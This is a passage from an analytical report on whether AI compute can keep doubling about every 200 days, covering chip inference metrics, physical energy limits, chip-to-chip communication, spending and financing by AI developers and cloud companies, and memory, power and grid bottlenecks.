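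Operators get around this by processing many requests together, so that each parameter the chip reads is used for all of them. This is harder with AI agents, which may work through a long history of files, commands and results. To avoid reprocessing that history, the model keeps a cache of intermediate results for every request, and these caches can fill a chip's memory. As SemiAnalysis explains, operators then have to move part of the caches to slower storage, and the speed of the whole system depends on how efficiently they do so.

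*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) describes an index, developed by Epoch AI's Jason Li, that accounts for memory and communication. The index estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once. The sample request has a cached history of 262,000 tokens and adds about 1,000 new ones, according to the Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026).

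In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li applied the index to all AI chips sold to date. Their capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold (90% interval 4.2 to 5.1) in the year to the second quarter of 2026, which corresponds to doubling every 166 days. Their 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold, or doubled every 265 days. Growth was therefore faster than the 200-day pace by the first measure and slower by the second.

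Most of the gap comes from Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which by mid-2026 made up half of the world's 8-bit capacity but 73% of its capacity for agents. By Li's index, one Blackwell GB300 can do the agent work of eight H200s, though its peak 16-bit speed is only about 2.5 times that of an H200, the last major Hopper chip. The GB300 also has more and faster memory, supports 4-bit numbers, and sits in a system that closely links 72 chips instead of eight.

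Tests on real systems suggest that specifications can understate such gains. In SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar*, the GB300 delivered up to 2.31 times as much work per dollar as the GB200, compared with at most 1.25 times expected from its specifications. The GB300's larger memory let operators divide the model among chips in a way that did not fit on the GB200. The research firm Artificial Analysis, in *All articles*, also reports a large jump from Hopper to Blackwell in a benchmark of how many coding agents a system can serve per megawatt.

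The size of the jump depends heavily on the test. Nvidia reports that the GB300 processes up to 15 times as much per megawatt as the H200 with the model DeepSeek V4 Pro, and up to 80 times as much with Kimi K3. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits each, which is more than the 1.1 terabytes of memory in a server with eight H200s. This may account for much of the larger figure.

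Li's index leaves out software and the features of each model. When Epoch AI compared it with measurements on Kimi K3, the GB300's actual throughput was about half the calculated value. Overstating every chip by the same factor would not affect the growth rate, but if the index overstates newer chips more, for example because their software is less mature, the true growth was below 4.6-fold.

Epoch AI expects growth to slow for two reasons. First, the chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, less than the stock's 4.6-fold growth. If additions keep growing at that rate, the stock's growth will settle toward 3.3 times a year, a doubling every 212 days. Second, the next generation of chips brings a smaller gain. By the index, Nvidia's new Rubin chip can do about 2.2 times the agent work of a GB300, while the GB300 can do eight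 times that of an H200.

Nvidia's own figures for Rubin are higher, at up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt when each user receives 160 tokens a second. Such a ratio can become very large at a speed the older system can barely reach, because the older system then serves few users at once. *Платформа NVIDIA Vera Rubin обошла конкурентов во всех тестах MLPerf Training v6.1*, on the trade site ServerNews, reports from Nvidia's announcement that Rubin was up to twice as fast per chip as the GB300 in the industry benchmark MLPerf Training. That is close to Epoch's estimate, although the benchmark measures training.

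### Energy per operation

If compute doubles every 200 days and energy efficiency improves by a factor of 1.34 a year, electricity use must grow about 2.6-fold a year. More efficient chips would slow that growth, but there is a limit to how efficient they can become.

The most basic limit is Landauer's bound, which the physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961. Erasing one bit of information must release at least this much heat:

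E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At 300 K, about room temperature, the bound is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules.

An H100 uses up to 700 watts and does 1.98 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second, so each operation takes about 3.5 × 10^−13 joules. That is 120 million times the minimum energy for erasing one bit. But ordinary circuits erase many bits in each multiplication or addition. If they erase 1,000, a round number for illustration, the H100 uses about 120,000 times the minimum. That leaves room for 17 doublings of energy efficiency, which would take about 40 years at an improvement of 1.34 times a year.

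Conventional chips will run into other limits much earlier. A transistor needs far more energy than Landauer's minimum to switch reliably despite random thermal noise, and chips also spend energy on charging their wires. A typical wire has a capacitance of about 0.2 picofarads per millimeter. At 0.7 volts, charging one millimeter of it dissipates about 5 × 10^−14 joules, or 17 million times Landauer's minimum. Sending eight bits that far can take as much energy as the H100 uses for an average operation. This is a major reason matrix units, which reuse numbers close to where they are stored, save so much energy.

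In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated the maximum energy efficiency of CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all of today's chips. They added up the energy used to switch transistors and charge wires, and the energy lost to current leaking through transistors that are off. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, roughly 200 times the efficiency of chips at the time.

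The remaining factor of 200 in efficiency is 7.6 doublings. If efficiency grows 1.34 times a year from 2023, chips would reach the limit in about 18 years, around 2041. If efficiency had to double every 200 days, so that compute could grow at that pace without using more power, they would reach it in only about four years. The factor of 200 is uncertain, but an error of a factor of two would change the four-year figure by only 200 days.

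*Predicting GPU Performance* (Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, 2022) fits a model to 1,948 graphics processors from 2006 to 2021 and assumes that transistors cannot shrink below roughly the size of a silicon atom. The model predicts that progress will stop between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 32-bit operations a second. AMD's MI325X already reaches 1.6 × 10^14, according to Epoch AI's data. The predicted limit applies to ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, but most of the recent gains came from matrix units and narrower number formats, so it restricts AI less than it may seem to.

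Several design changes could relax these limits:

- Stacking memory on top of the processor shortens the wires, and doing some calculations inside the memory avoids part of the data movement. Stacked layers are harder to cool.
- Optical links use less energy than electrical ones over longer distances, but converting signals between light and electricity also takes energy.
- Lower voltage saves energy in proportion to its square, at the cost of slower switching and more errors.
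- Reversible circuits avoid erasing information, so Landauer's bound does not apply to their intermediate steps. They need to run slowly to save energy, and no one has built a competitive AI chip this way.

Cooling a chip does not lower the minimum total energy per bit under Landauer's bound once refrigeration is included. At 77 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, the minimum heat per bit is about a quarter of its room-temperature value. But even a perfect refrigerator needs about 2.9 joules to move each joule of heat from 77 K to room temperature, which cancels the saving. Cooling can still help real transistors, which operate far above the bound.

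### Moving data between chips

Adding chips to a training run also becomes less effective at some point. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis of data movement found that three-month runs would start to lose efficiency at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP and would be infeasible with current technology at about 2 × 10^31 FLOP. The first figure is 40 times the compute used to train Grok 4. Counting from Grok 4's release, training compute would reach that level in mid-2028 if it doubled every 200 days, or in late 2027 if it grew fivefold a year.

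The problem arises because training is partly sequential. A model processes a batch of examples, adjusts its parameters, and only then starts on the next batch. Within each step, the data must pass through the layers one after another, forward and then backward. Using more chips divides each layer into smaller pieces, so each chip has less to calculate between exchanges with the others, and eventually the chips spend much of their time waiting.

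In a simplified example, a 90-day training run uses 2 × 10^28 FLOP (C), with 20 training tokens per parameter and batches of 50 million tokens. The formula C ≈ 6 × N × D then gives about 13 trillion parameters (N) and 260 trillion tokens (D). The run has about 5 million steps, so each can take 1.5 seconds. With 8-bit numbers and 40% utilization, the run would need more than 3 million H100s.

With a thousand times as much compute, both parameters and tokens rise about 32-fold. If the batch size stays the same, each step must finish in about 0.05 seconds. In a model with 200 layers, that leaves about 0.1 milliseconds for each pass through a layer, including every exchange of data among millions of chips. Faster arithmetic would not help, because even a small message takes time to travel between chips.

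Hardware trends do not make this easier. Ohio State University researchers said at a 2026 conference that chips' computing speed keeps growing faster than their ability to communicate, according to Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*. SemiAnalysis reports in *InferenceX Articles* that memory bandwidth grows two- to threefold with each chip generation, while memory latency, the delay before data start to arrive, has not improved.

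Distance adds further delay, since light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometers through optical fiber. That is short compared with a training step of 1.5 seconds, so distant sites can each process part of a batch and combine their results once per step, if the link between them can carry enough data. But exchanging data at every layer would slow the run severely.

Larger batches would relax the limit most directly, since the run would need fewer steps. Epoch AI found that larger batches could allow much larger runs, but beyond a certain size, adding more examples to a batch adds little to what the model learns. Models with fewer, wider layers would also need fewer sequential exchanges, if developers can make them perform as well as deeper ones. Hardware designers can connect more chips through fast links, as Nvidia did when it went from groups of eight chips to groups of 72.

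Longer training runs would also delay the drop in efficiency. In the simplified calculation, the number of steps grows with the square root of compute, so tripling the run from three months to nine allows nine times as much compute with the same time per step. Efficiency would then drop at as much as 2 × 10^29 FLOP instead of 2 × 10^28, a level reached about 630 days later at the 200-day pace.

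## What the pace costs and who could pay

On a fixed budget, better chips supply only about a third of the 200-day pace, so the rest has to come from higher spending. Researchers calculated the cost of compute growth in 2018 and again in 2022. Both calculations used the faster 3.4-month doubling that OpenAI had reported, and their forecasts can now be compared with what happened.

### Forecasts from 2018 and 2022

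In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) calculated how long anyone could afford to continue OpenAI's trend. The calculation used the cost of the largest experiment at the time, how fast that cost was rising, and the most anyone would pay.

The compute used in the largest experiments was growing about tenfold a year, while the price of compute was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years. The cost of the largest experiment would therefore rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million. Its final training run would have cost $35 million at Google's public rental prices, but he assumed that Google's own costs were about a tenth of that and added an allowance for earlier experiments.

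Carey based the upper limit on the largest technical projects of the US government. In their peak years, the Manhattan Project cost about 1% of GDP and the Apollo program about 0.5%. In 2018, 1% of US GDP was about $200 billion, or 20,000 times the cost of AlphaGo Zero, and the cost of following the trend would reach that amount in five to six years. A company with a research budget of $20 billion, roughly that of Amazon or Google, could keep up with the trend for 3.5 to 4.5 years. If special-purpose chips made compute another thousand times cheaper, the trend could last three or four years longer. Carey concluded that it would end within 3.5 to 10 years unless the economy changed drastically.

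Compute growth never reached these limits, because it had already begun to slow around 2018. Carey's $20 billion experiment would have used about 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP around 2022. The largest known training run, for Grok 4 in 2025, used less than half that. Carey had warned that his dates were upper bounds. OpenAI's Greg Brockman, by contrast, had told a US House committee that he expected the trend to continue for five years with proven hardware.

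In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, a reply to OpenAI from the same year, Garfinkel argued that the trend was a reason for pessimism. If compute had grown faster than people thought, each unit of it had produced less progress than they thought, and the growth would also end sooner. Barring major changes, he expected progress to slow fairly soon and the results until then to be underwhelming. In other fields, such as drug development, people usually see rapidly rising research spending as a bad sign for future progress.

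Garfinkel was right that the growth could not last, but it slowed to a factor of four or five a year instead of stopping. The largest known training run grew about 1,600-fold between GPT-3 in 2020 and Grok 4, and models became far more capable. His point about returns may still be correct, because even low returns can add up over so many doublings. A reader who commented on *On AI and Compute*, a 2019 essay about both replies, was closer to what followed in expecting manufacturers to build more chip factories if a new use of processors attracted enough money.

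In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) made a similar calculation for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. They used the rental price of a Google TPU v3 chip. The chip needed about 57 hours, at a cost of about $450, to do one petaFLOPS-day of computation (8.6 × 10^19 FLOP). At that price, training GPT-3 on chips always running at full speed would have cost $1.65 million. Lohn and Musser thought $4.6 million was more realistic but kept the lower figure to avoid exaggerating future costs.

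They then extended OpenAI's trend line at constant prices:

| Date | Cost of the largest run on the trend line | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | over $450 million | |
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion | National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory |
| May 2023 | $13 billion | Search for the Higgs boson |
| October 2024 | $450 billion | One year of the Apollo program, as a share of GDP |
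| June 2026 | over $20 trillion | US GDP |

Cheaper compute made little difference. The cost would pass US GDP in November 2026 if compute per dollar doubled every four years, and in May 2027 if it doubled every two. Lohn and Musser also checked the supply of chips. They estimated, probably too generously, that 35 million AI chips went into data centers each year. By December 2025, a single training run on the trend line would need all of them for three years. Ten times as many chips would have delayed this by only a year.

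Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest and might already have broken, since GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend predicted for its release date. Later data confirmed this. At the 2022 TPU price, the Grok 4 run would have cost about $2.6 billion, less than the fusion laboratory. They also expected future progress to rely more on better algorithms and specialized applications than on larger runs. Compute did grow more slowly, but still fast enough to keep driving progress.

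Large errors in the starting cost or the maximum budget would have had little effect on either forecast because the trend was so steep. At a doubling every 3.4 months, a tenfold error in either figure moves the end date by less than a year. At the 200-day pace, spending takes about 2.7 years to grow tenfold, so the same error moves the end date by about 2.7 years.

### The spending that the pace requires

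If new chip capacity is to grow 3.5-fold a year while price-performance improves 49% a year, spending must grow about 2.4-fold a year (3.5 / 1.49).

In May 2026, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI capex would approach $1 trillion a year during 2026. That is almost 1% of world output and 3% of US GDP. The table starts from that level, in constant prices, and assumes that world output grows 3% a year. The last column shows what capex would be if it grew 70% a year, close to its recent rate.

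| Year | Spending at the 200-day pace | Share of world output | Spending at 70% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $1 trillion | almost 1% | $1 trillion |
| 2027 | $2.4 trillion | 2% | $1.7 trillion |
| 2028 | $5.6 trillion | 5% | $2.9 trillion |
| 2029 | $13 trillion | 11% | $4.9 trillion |

Even at the favorable end of Epoch AI's 90% interval for price-performance, the bill for 2029 would be about $10 trillion, and it could be as high as $18 trillion at the other end. At the central rate, the bill would reach $32 trillion in 2030. That is about a quarter of world output, roughly the share the world now invests in everything, including homes, roads and factories.

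The true requirement may be slightly higher because capex also pays for buildings, cooling and power equipment. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt data center at $38 billion, and servers at 60% of the total cost of owning one. If the non-server part costs the same per watt every year, computing per dollar spent on it grows only as fast as energy efficiency, about 1.34-fold a year. That spending would then need to grow 2.6-fold a year.

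The method fits the recent record well. Capex at the five largest cloud companies has grown about 70% a year, and 1.70 × 1.49 is about 2.5. Epoch AI finds that new computing capacity has grown by the same factor each year since 2024.

The close match is partly luck. The five companies do not buy all the AI chips, their capex includes other things, and the two growth rates cover slightly different periods. The interval for price-performance alone allows anything from 2.3 to 2.8. You's May article used an older estimate of about 30% a year for price-performance, which gives 2.2. At 30%, the 200-day pace would need spending to grow 2.7-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold.

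If spending keeps growing 70% a year, price-performance would have to improve about 2.1-fold a year for compute performance to keep doubling about every 200 days. It improved almost that fast in 2025, but its average rate has been slower.

### How some developers have outgrown the industry

A developer can increase its compute faster than the industry does by taking a larger share of the industry's total. OpenAI reported that its data centers had a power capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures to about 103,000, 386,000 and 1.74 million H100-equivalents (90% interval for the last figure: 1.25 to 2.19 million). OpenAI's compute therefore grew 17-fold in two years, doubling every 179 days. Power capacity grew about threefold a year, and more efficient chips raised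 compute per watt by about a third a year.

Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure started lower than OpenAI's but has grown fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. By its figures, Anthropic spent $433 million in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, on the company's filing for its stock market listing, reports that these expenses rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the first nine months of 2026 compared with the same period of 2025. That implies an increase from about $4.4 billion to $18.8 billion.

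Both companies rent most of this hardware from cloud companies, so neither has to pay the full price in advance. They have also taken over capacity that other developers were using. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year.

You's May article explains why this cannot go on for long. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15% to 20% of the AI compute in operation. In his example, they start at 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples. Their share then grows by a third every year and doubles in about two and a half years.

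The world's total may grow more slowly than that, because new capacity is now growing only 2.5-fold a year. The next table therefore adds two cases to You's.

| Years from start | Labs 4×, world 3× | Labs 3.5×, world 2.5× | Labs 4×, world 2.5× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 28% | 32% |
| 2 | 36% | 39% | 51% |
| 3 | 47% | 55% | 82% |
| 4 | 63% | 77% | impossible |
| 5 | 84% | impossible | |

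Growth would probably slow well before two companies used nearly all AI compute. Cloud customers have reserved much of the rest under long contracts, and companies such as Google and Meta need chips for advertising, recommendations and their own models. Other frontier developers are also trying to expand. By Epoch AI's median estimates, the five largest developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or about 38% of the total in operation. If all five quadrupled their compute every year while the total tripled, they would need all the compute in operation in less than three and a half years.

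Once a developer's share of the industry's compute stops growing, its compute can grow only as fast as the industry's. By You's calculation, fourfold growth would then require capex to more than double every year. He thinks such growth from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 would be feasible only if AI began to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

OpenAI still plans to grow rapidly, forecasting power capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts at the end of 2027, its capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year from 2025. With chips becoming a third more efficient each year, its compute would grow about 3.3-fold a year, slightly less than doubling every 200 days requires.

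### What the cloud companies can pay

Most of the money for new AI hardware comes from Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. FactSet (2026), a financial data company, reports that their combined capital spending rose from $95 billion in fiscal 2020 to around $490 billion in the 12 months to May 2026. Until recently they could pay for this spending from operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before investment.

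In June 2026, Epoch AI fitted trends to the five companies' quarterly accounts since the release of GPT-4. Their capex had grown about 70% a year and their operating cash flow about 23%. If both trends continued, capex would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

On the companies' individual trends, Oracle had already passed that point and Amazon was reaching it at the time. Alphabet would follow in early 2027, Meta in the third quarter of 2027 and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2028. Starting the cash-flow trend at a different date moves the combined crossover a quarter earlier or later. Epoch AI did not model the extra cash that the new data centers may bring in.

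The cash left after capital spending can shrink quickly. At Amazon, it fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in the 12 months to March 2026, even though operating cash flow rose 30% to $148.5 billion (The Next Web, 2026).

A company can spend more than its current cash flow and still make a profit, because accountants spread the cost of a server over its working life. All five companies remain profitable, but they have to cover the difference with savings, loans or new shares. If capex starts level with cash flow, then grows 70% a year while cash flow grows 23%, these sources must cover 28% of capex after one year and 48% after two. If capex instead grows 2.4-fold a year, they must cover about half after one year and three quarters after two.

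The Next Web, citing figures from Reuters, reports that Wall Street's consensus forecast for AI capex in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July. Over the two years to 2027, analysts expected the five companies' capex to rise by about $534 billion and the cash coming in by only about $340 billion.

Analysts expect the five companies' capex to grow much more slowly after 2026. FactSet's estimates are more than $690 billion for fiscal 2026, up by over 80%, and more than $900 billion for fiscal 2028, which is growth of only about 14% a year. The estimates for 2026 were far too low at the start of the year, so those for 2028 may be too. But capex in 2028 would have to be more than four times FactSet's estimate to match the 200-day pace.

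Even under these forecasts, the five companies would make up an unusually large share of corporate capex. S&P Global (2026) reports that analysts expect them to account for 52% of capex by S&P 500 companies by 2028, up from 13% in 2020 and 30% in 2025.

### Borrowing and selling shares

Companies have found outside money so far. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares and Amazon and Nvidia sold bonds. FactSet expects companies to fund many data centers through leases and joint ventures, which keep some of the debt off their balance sheets.

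Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how a young company can obtain hardware it could not buy on its own. Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Investors have since lent nearly $50 billion for computing systems and data centers that Anthropic will use.

The largest part is $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments cover the interest and repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, investors can recover some of their money from the equipment.

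Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, has promised to cover much of any loss on $30 billion of this debt. Most of that portion pays 5.75% interest. The remaining $4.5 billion has no such guarantee and is repaid last, and investors demanded 8.5% for it. The data center loans total about $15.2 billion for 1.43 gigawatts of computing equipment. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent these sites for Anthropic's use, and Google will similarly cover part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying rent.

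Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone want to use the same arrangement for more than 20 gigawatts of systems through 2028. At $38 billion per gigawatt, 20 gigawatts would cost about $760 billion. But keeping the 200-day pace would require spending about $8 trillion in 2027 and 2028 combined, roughly ten times as much.

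A general decline in AI demand could hurt Broadcom and Google just as Anthropic struggled to pay, which would weaken their guarantees. Both companies can reassure lenders because they have other income that does not depend on Anthropic, but they also profit from AI spending. This risk becomes more serious as the sums grow. Suppliers are also buying shares in their customers. The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Microsoft and Google led a $26 billion private purchase of Anthropic shares in November 2026.

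That same week, Anthropic raised another $81 billion from the public in the largest stock market debut on record. About half of the institutions that applied for shares received none. Anthropic now holds about $230 billion in cash, which would pay for roughly six gigawatts of data centers. The $107 billion from the two sales would cover less than six weeks of the world's AI capital spending at $1 trillion a year.

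Investors were less confident about the industry as a whole. The Nasdaq, a US stock index with many technology companies, had fallen more than 11% since early October, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). An analyst told the broadcaster that many people were worried about a bubble and the return on AI investment.

### Revenue and the developers' own plans

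Lenders and shareholders expect revenue from AI customers to repay them eventually. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024 and grew more than fourfold in 2025. It then rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, much faster than doubling every 200 days. The total is slightly inflated because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud platforms as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

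Anthropic's revenue growth may be slowing. Its revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third, so it grew 2.4-fold and then 1.5-fold. Even at the lower rate, revenue would more than quadruple in a year. Financial Express reports that Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Compute and infrastructure took up nearly 60% of its third-quarter revenue.

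OpenAI told investors in October that its annualized revenue had reached $50 billion and would rise to $70 billion by the end of the year, according to Reuters' sources cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*.

Both companies have promised to pay for far more compute than their current revenue could support. Anthropic's commitments come to about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, and run until 2045. Spread evenly, they would cost about $47 billion a year, slightly more than it spends now. But some payments fall due much sooner, including those on its five-year TPU lease. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* concludes that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending. If demand for its coding tools is close to saturation, the company could struggle to meet its obligations.

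OpenAI had made $1.4 trillion of commitments by late 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s*. At the time, OpenAI forecast an operating loss of $74 billion for 2028, about three quarters of that year's expected revenue. SaaStr's *Anthropic just passed OpenAI in revenue* gives different OpenAI projections, with $121 billion of compute spending in 2028, a loss of $85 billion, and no break-even until after 2030.

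OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If the $121 billion for 2028 covers the same costs, spending would grow about 1.6-fold a year. With price-performance improving 49% a year, the compute OpenAI buys each year would grow about 2.3-fold annually, doubling about every 300 days. But SaaStr compares the $121 billion with Anthropic's training costs, so that figure may leave out the compute that serves customers. In that case, total spending would grow faster.

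### Whether revenue or economic growth could carry the spending

The case for optimism rests mainly on demand. Rental prices for AI chips had risen by about 30% in 2026 (You), a sign that customers wanted more than the industry could supply. More compute lets developers train better models and serve more users, which brings in revenue for the next round of investment. If each improvement opens a new market, as coding agents did in late 2025, revenue could keep growing at rates that no earlier industry of this size has sustained.

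Revenue growth might also slow, according to You and Bye. Some of it comes from better models, and some from new customers adopting models that already exist. Adoption slows once most of the likely customers have signed up. OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in the year after ChatGPT's release, but only threefold in 2024. The surge in revenue from coding agents could slow in the same way.

Even if AI revenue kept growing rapidly, it would not pay for the 200-day pace. The whole generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year, according to an estimate cited by You and Bye, or about a fifth of AI capex. If this revenue tripled every year and capex grew 70% a year, revenue would catch up in less than three years, at about $4.5 trillion a year. If capex instead grew 2.4-fold a year, catching up would take almost seven years, and both would then be about three times the size of today's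 world economy.

This comparison is somewhat harsh because much of the hardware improves advertising and other products outside the generative AI market. Chips also generate revenue for several years, so revenue in a given year need not match that year's capex. A different starting ratio would change the dates, but spending that grows 2.4-fold a year would still outgrow any economy that grows like today's.

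Faster economic growth would not sustain the 200-day pace for much longer. If the world were willing to spend up to 10% of its output on AI hardware, a larger share than the Manhattan Project and Apollo took of the US economy, the spending needed to keep up the pace would reach that limit in about 2.9 years with output growing 3% a year. If AI raised growth to 30% a year, far above anything in modern history, it would take about four years. World output would have to grow 2.4-fold a year to hold the share constant.

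Investment could also stop growing long before such a limit. S&P Global says earlier investment booms reversed when the return on the next investment no longer exceeded the cost of financing it. Companies then spend less for a while. Because data centers and factories take years to plan and build, companies may still be adding capacity when that happens.

Compute would keep growing after a slowdown, because better chips make each dollar buy more. The last table shows how fast new capacity would double at different rates of spending growth, if price-performance keeps improving 49% a year.

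| Growth in spending | Growth in new capacity per year | Doubling time in days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5× | 630 |
| 14% a year, as in FactSet's estimates for 2026–2028 | 1.7× | 480 |
| 70% a year, the recent trend | 2.5× | 270 |
| 140% a year | 3.5× | 200 |

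## Factories, power supply and construction times

A buyer with enough money still has to wait for chips, buildings and electricity. A factory (a fab) prints the circuits of many AI processors on a silicon wafer. In advanced packaging, the manufacturer joins each processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply it with data. The finished chips go into servers in a data center, which needs transformers, cooling, and either a grid connection or its own generators. Once spare capacity runs out, the stage that expands most slowly limits how much computing capacity the industry can add.

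### How fast each link can expand

Companies publish few current figures on factory capacity, so the table mixes measured growth with forecasts. The growth figures for wafers, packaging and memory come from a 2024 study by Epoch AI. TSMC is the Taiwanese company that makes most of the leading AI chips.

| Link | Growth | Time for an expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge wafers | 5–20% a year (forecast) | About 2 years to upgrade a fab, 4–5 to build one |
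| Advanced packaging | 60% a year through 2026 (TSMC's plan) | About 1 year for TSMC's planned doubling in 2024 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 45–60% a year (forecasts) | About 2 years for a new factory |
| AI data centers | Tenfold in the two years to September 2026 | 2 years or less for the fastest gigawatt sites |
| Gas turbines | Orders up 70% in 2025 | About 5 years for delivery |
| Transformers | No comparable figure | 2–3 years for delivery |
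| Grid connections | Requests in Texas up more than 3.5-fold from December 2024 to January 2026 | 5–10 years in many places |

Factories don't have to expand as fast as compute, because chips keep getting faster. Epoch AI's study assumed that chips get 44% faster each year. For new capacity to double every 200 days, the number of chips would have to grow about 2.5-fold a year. If packaging capacity grows 60% a year, new compute capacity can grow only about 2.3-fold a year, or double about every 300 days.

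Wafer production grows much more slowly, but it has not been the main limit because AI chips used so few wafers. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's H100 production in 2024 would need only about 5% of the capacity of TSMC's 5-nanometer process, so AI chips could take wafers from phones and other products. New computing capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If chips improve 44% a year, that growth takes roughly 1.7 times as many wafers each year, and AI's share would have reached about 15% by 2026. At the 200-day pace, it would reach 100% in about two more years, and growth would then depend on new fabs.

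### The memory shortage

Packaging limited chip production in 2024 and 2025, and memory became a second bottleneck in late 2025. A gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, and the leading AI chips are going from less than 150 gigabytes of HBM each in 2023 to more than 1,000 by 2027. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while inventories fell from almost four months of supply to about three weeks.

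In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026), the International Energy Agency expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. Early that year, analysts estimated that production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) could support at most about 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year through 2027.

That limit can be compared with the growth in chips. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents and 946 megawatts of power for computing hardware, or 0.63 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The next table applies this ratio to the chips added in 2026. For 2027, it uses a lower ratio, based on an assumed 1.34-fold improvement in computing per watt.

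| New capacity | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 200-day pace | 51 million H100-equivalents, 32 GW | 180 million, 85 GW |
| Growth of 2.5 times a year | 33 million, 21 GW | 81 million, 38 GW |
| Memory limit | about 25 GW | about 25 GW |

Memory supply is enough to sustain the recent trend in 2026 but not doubling every 200 days, and in 2027 it is too low for either. If the limit stayed at 25 gigawatts, new capacity would grow only about 1.6-fold in 2027. The real limit is probably higher, because manufacturers can convert production lines from ordinary memory to HBM, as they did in 2024. But new factories started in 2026 will add little before 2028.

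### Turbines, transformers and the grid

A developer can put up a building faster than a utility can connect it. Transmission lines in the United States typically take about ten years to complete, and power plants there have waited about five years for a grid connection. Transformer deliveries took up to two years in 2024 and now take two to three.

Many developers are trying to avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating electricity on site, mostly with natural gas, but they then have to wait for turbines. The IEA calculates that a site without a grid connection needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its load, because it needs spare generators and must handle sudden swings in demand. About a fifth of such US projects had started clearing land or building by the spring. The IEA expects onsite gas to supply 15 to 27 gigawatts of data centers by 2030.

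Developers announce far more projects than they will build. In Texas, requests to connect large electricity users, mostly data centers, rose from 63 gigawatts in December 2024 to more than 230 in January 2026. Record demand on the state's grid is 85 gigawatts. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) forecasts that developers will build half of the proposed data centers above 100 megawatts, and that half of those built will reach their planned power.

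New proposals may also have stopped growing. Developers proposed twice as much power for such sites in 2025 as in 2024, but Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026) finds that proposals in the first half of 2026 continued at about the 2025 rate. The backlog is large enough that this may not slow construction for several years.

### Epoch AI's 2024 study of limits to 2030

The 2024 study examined whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030, which is slightly faster than doubling every 200 days. The researchers considered four possible limits: power, chip production, data, and delays in communication between chips. For each, they estimated the supply in 2030 and the largest training run it would allow.

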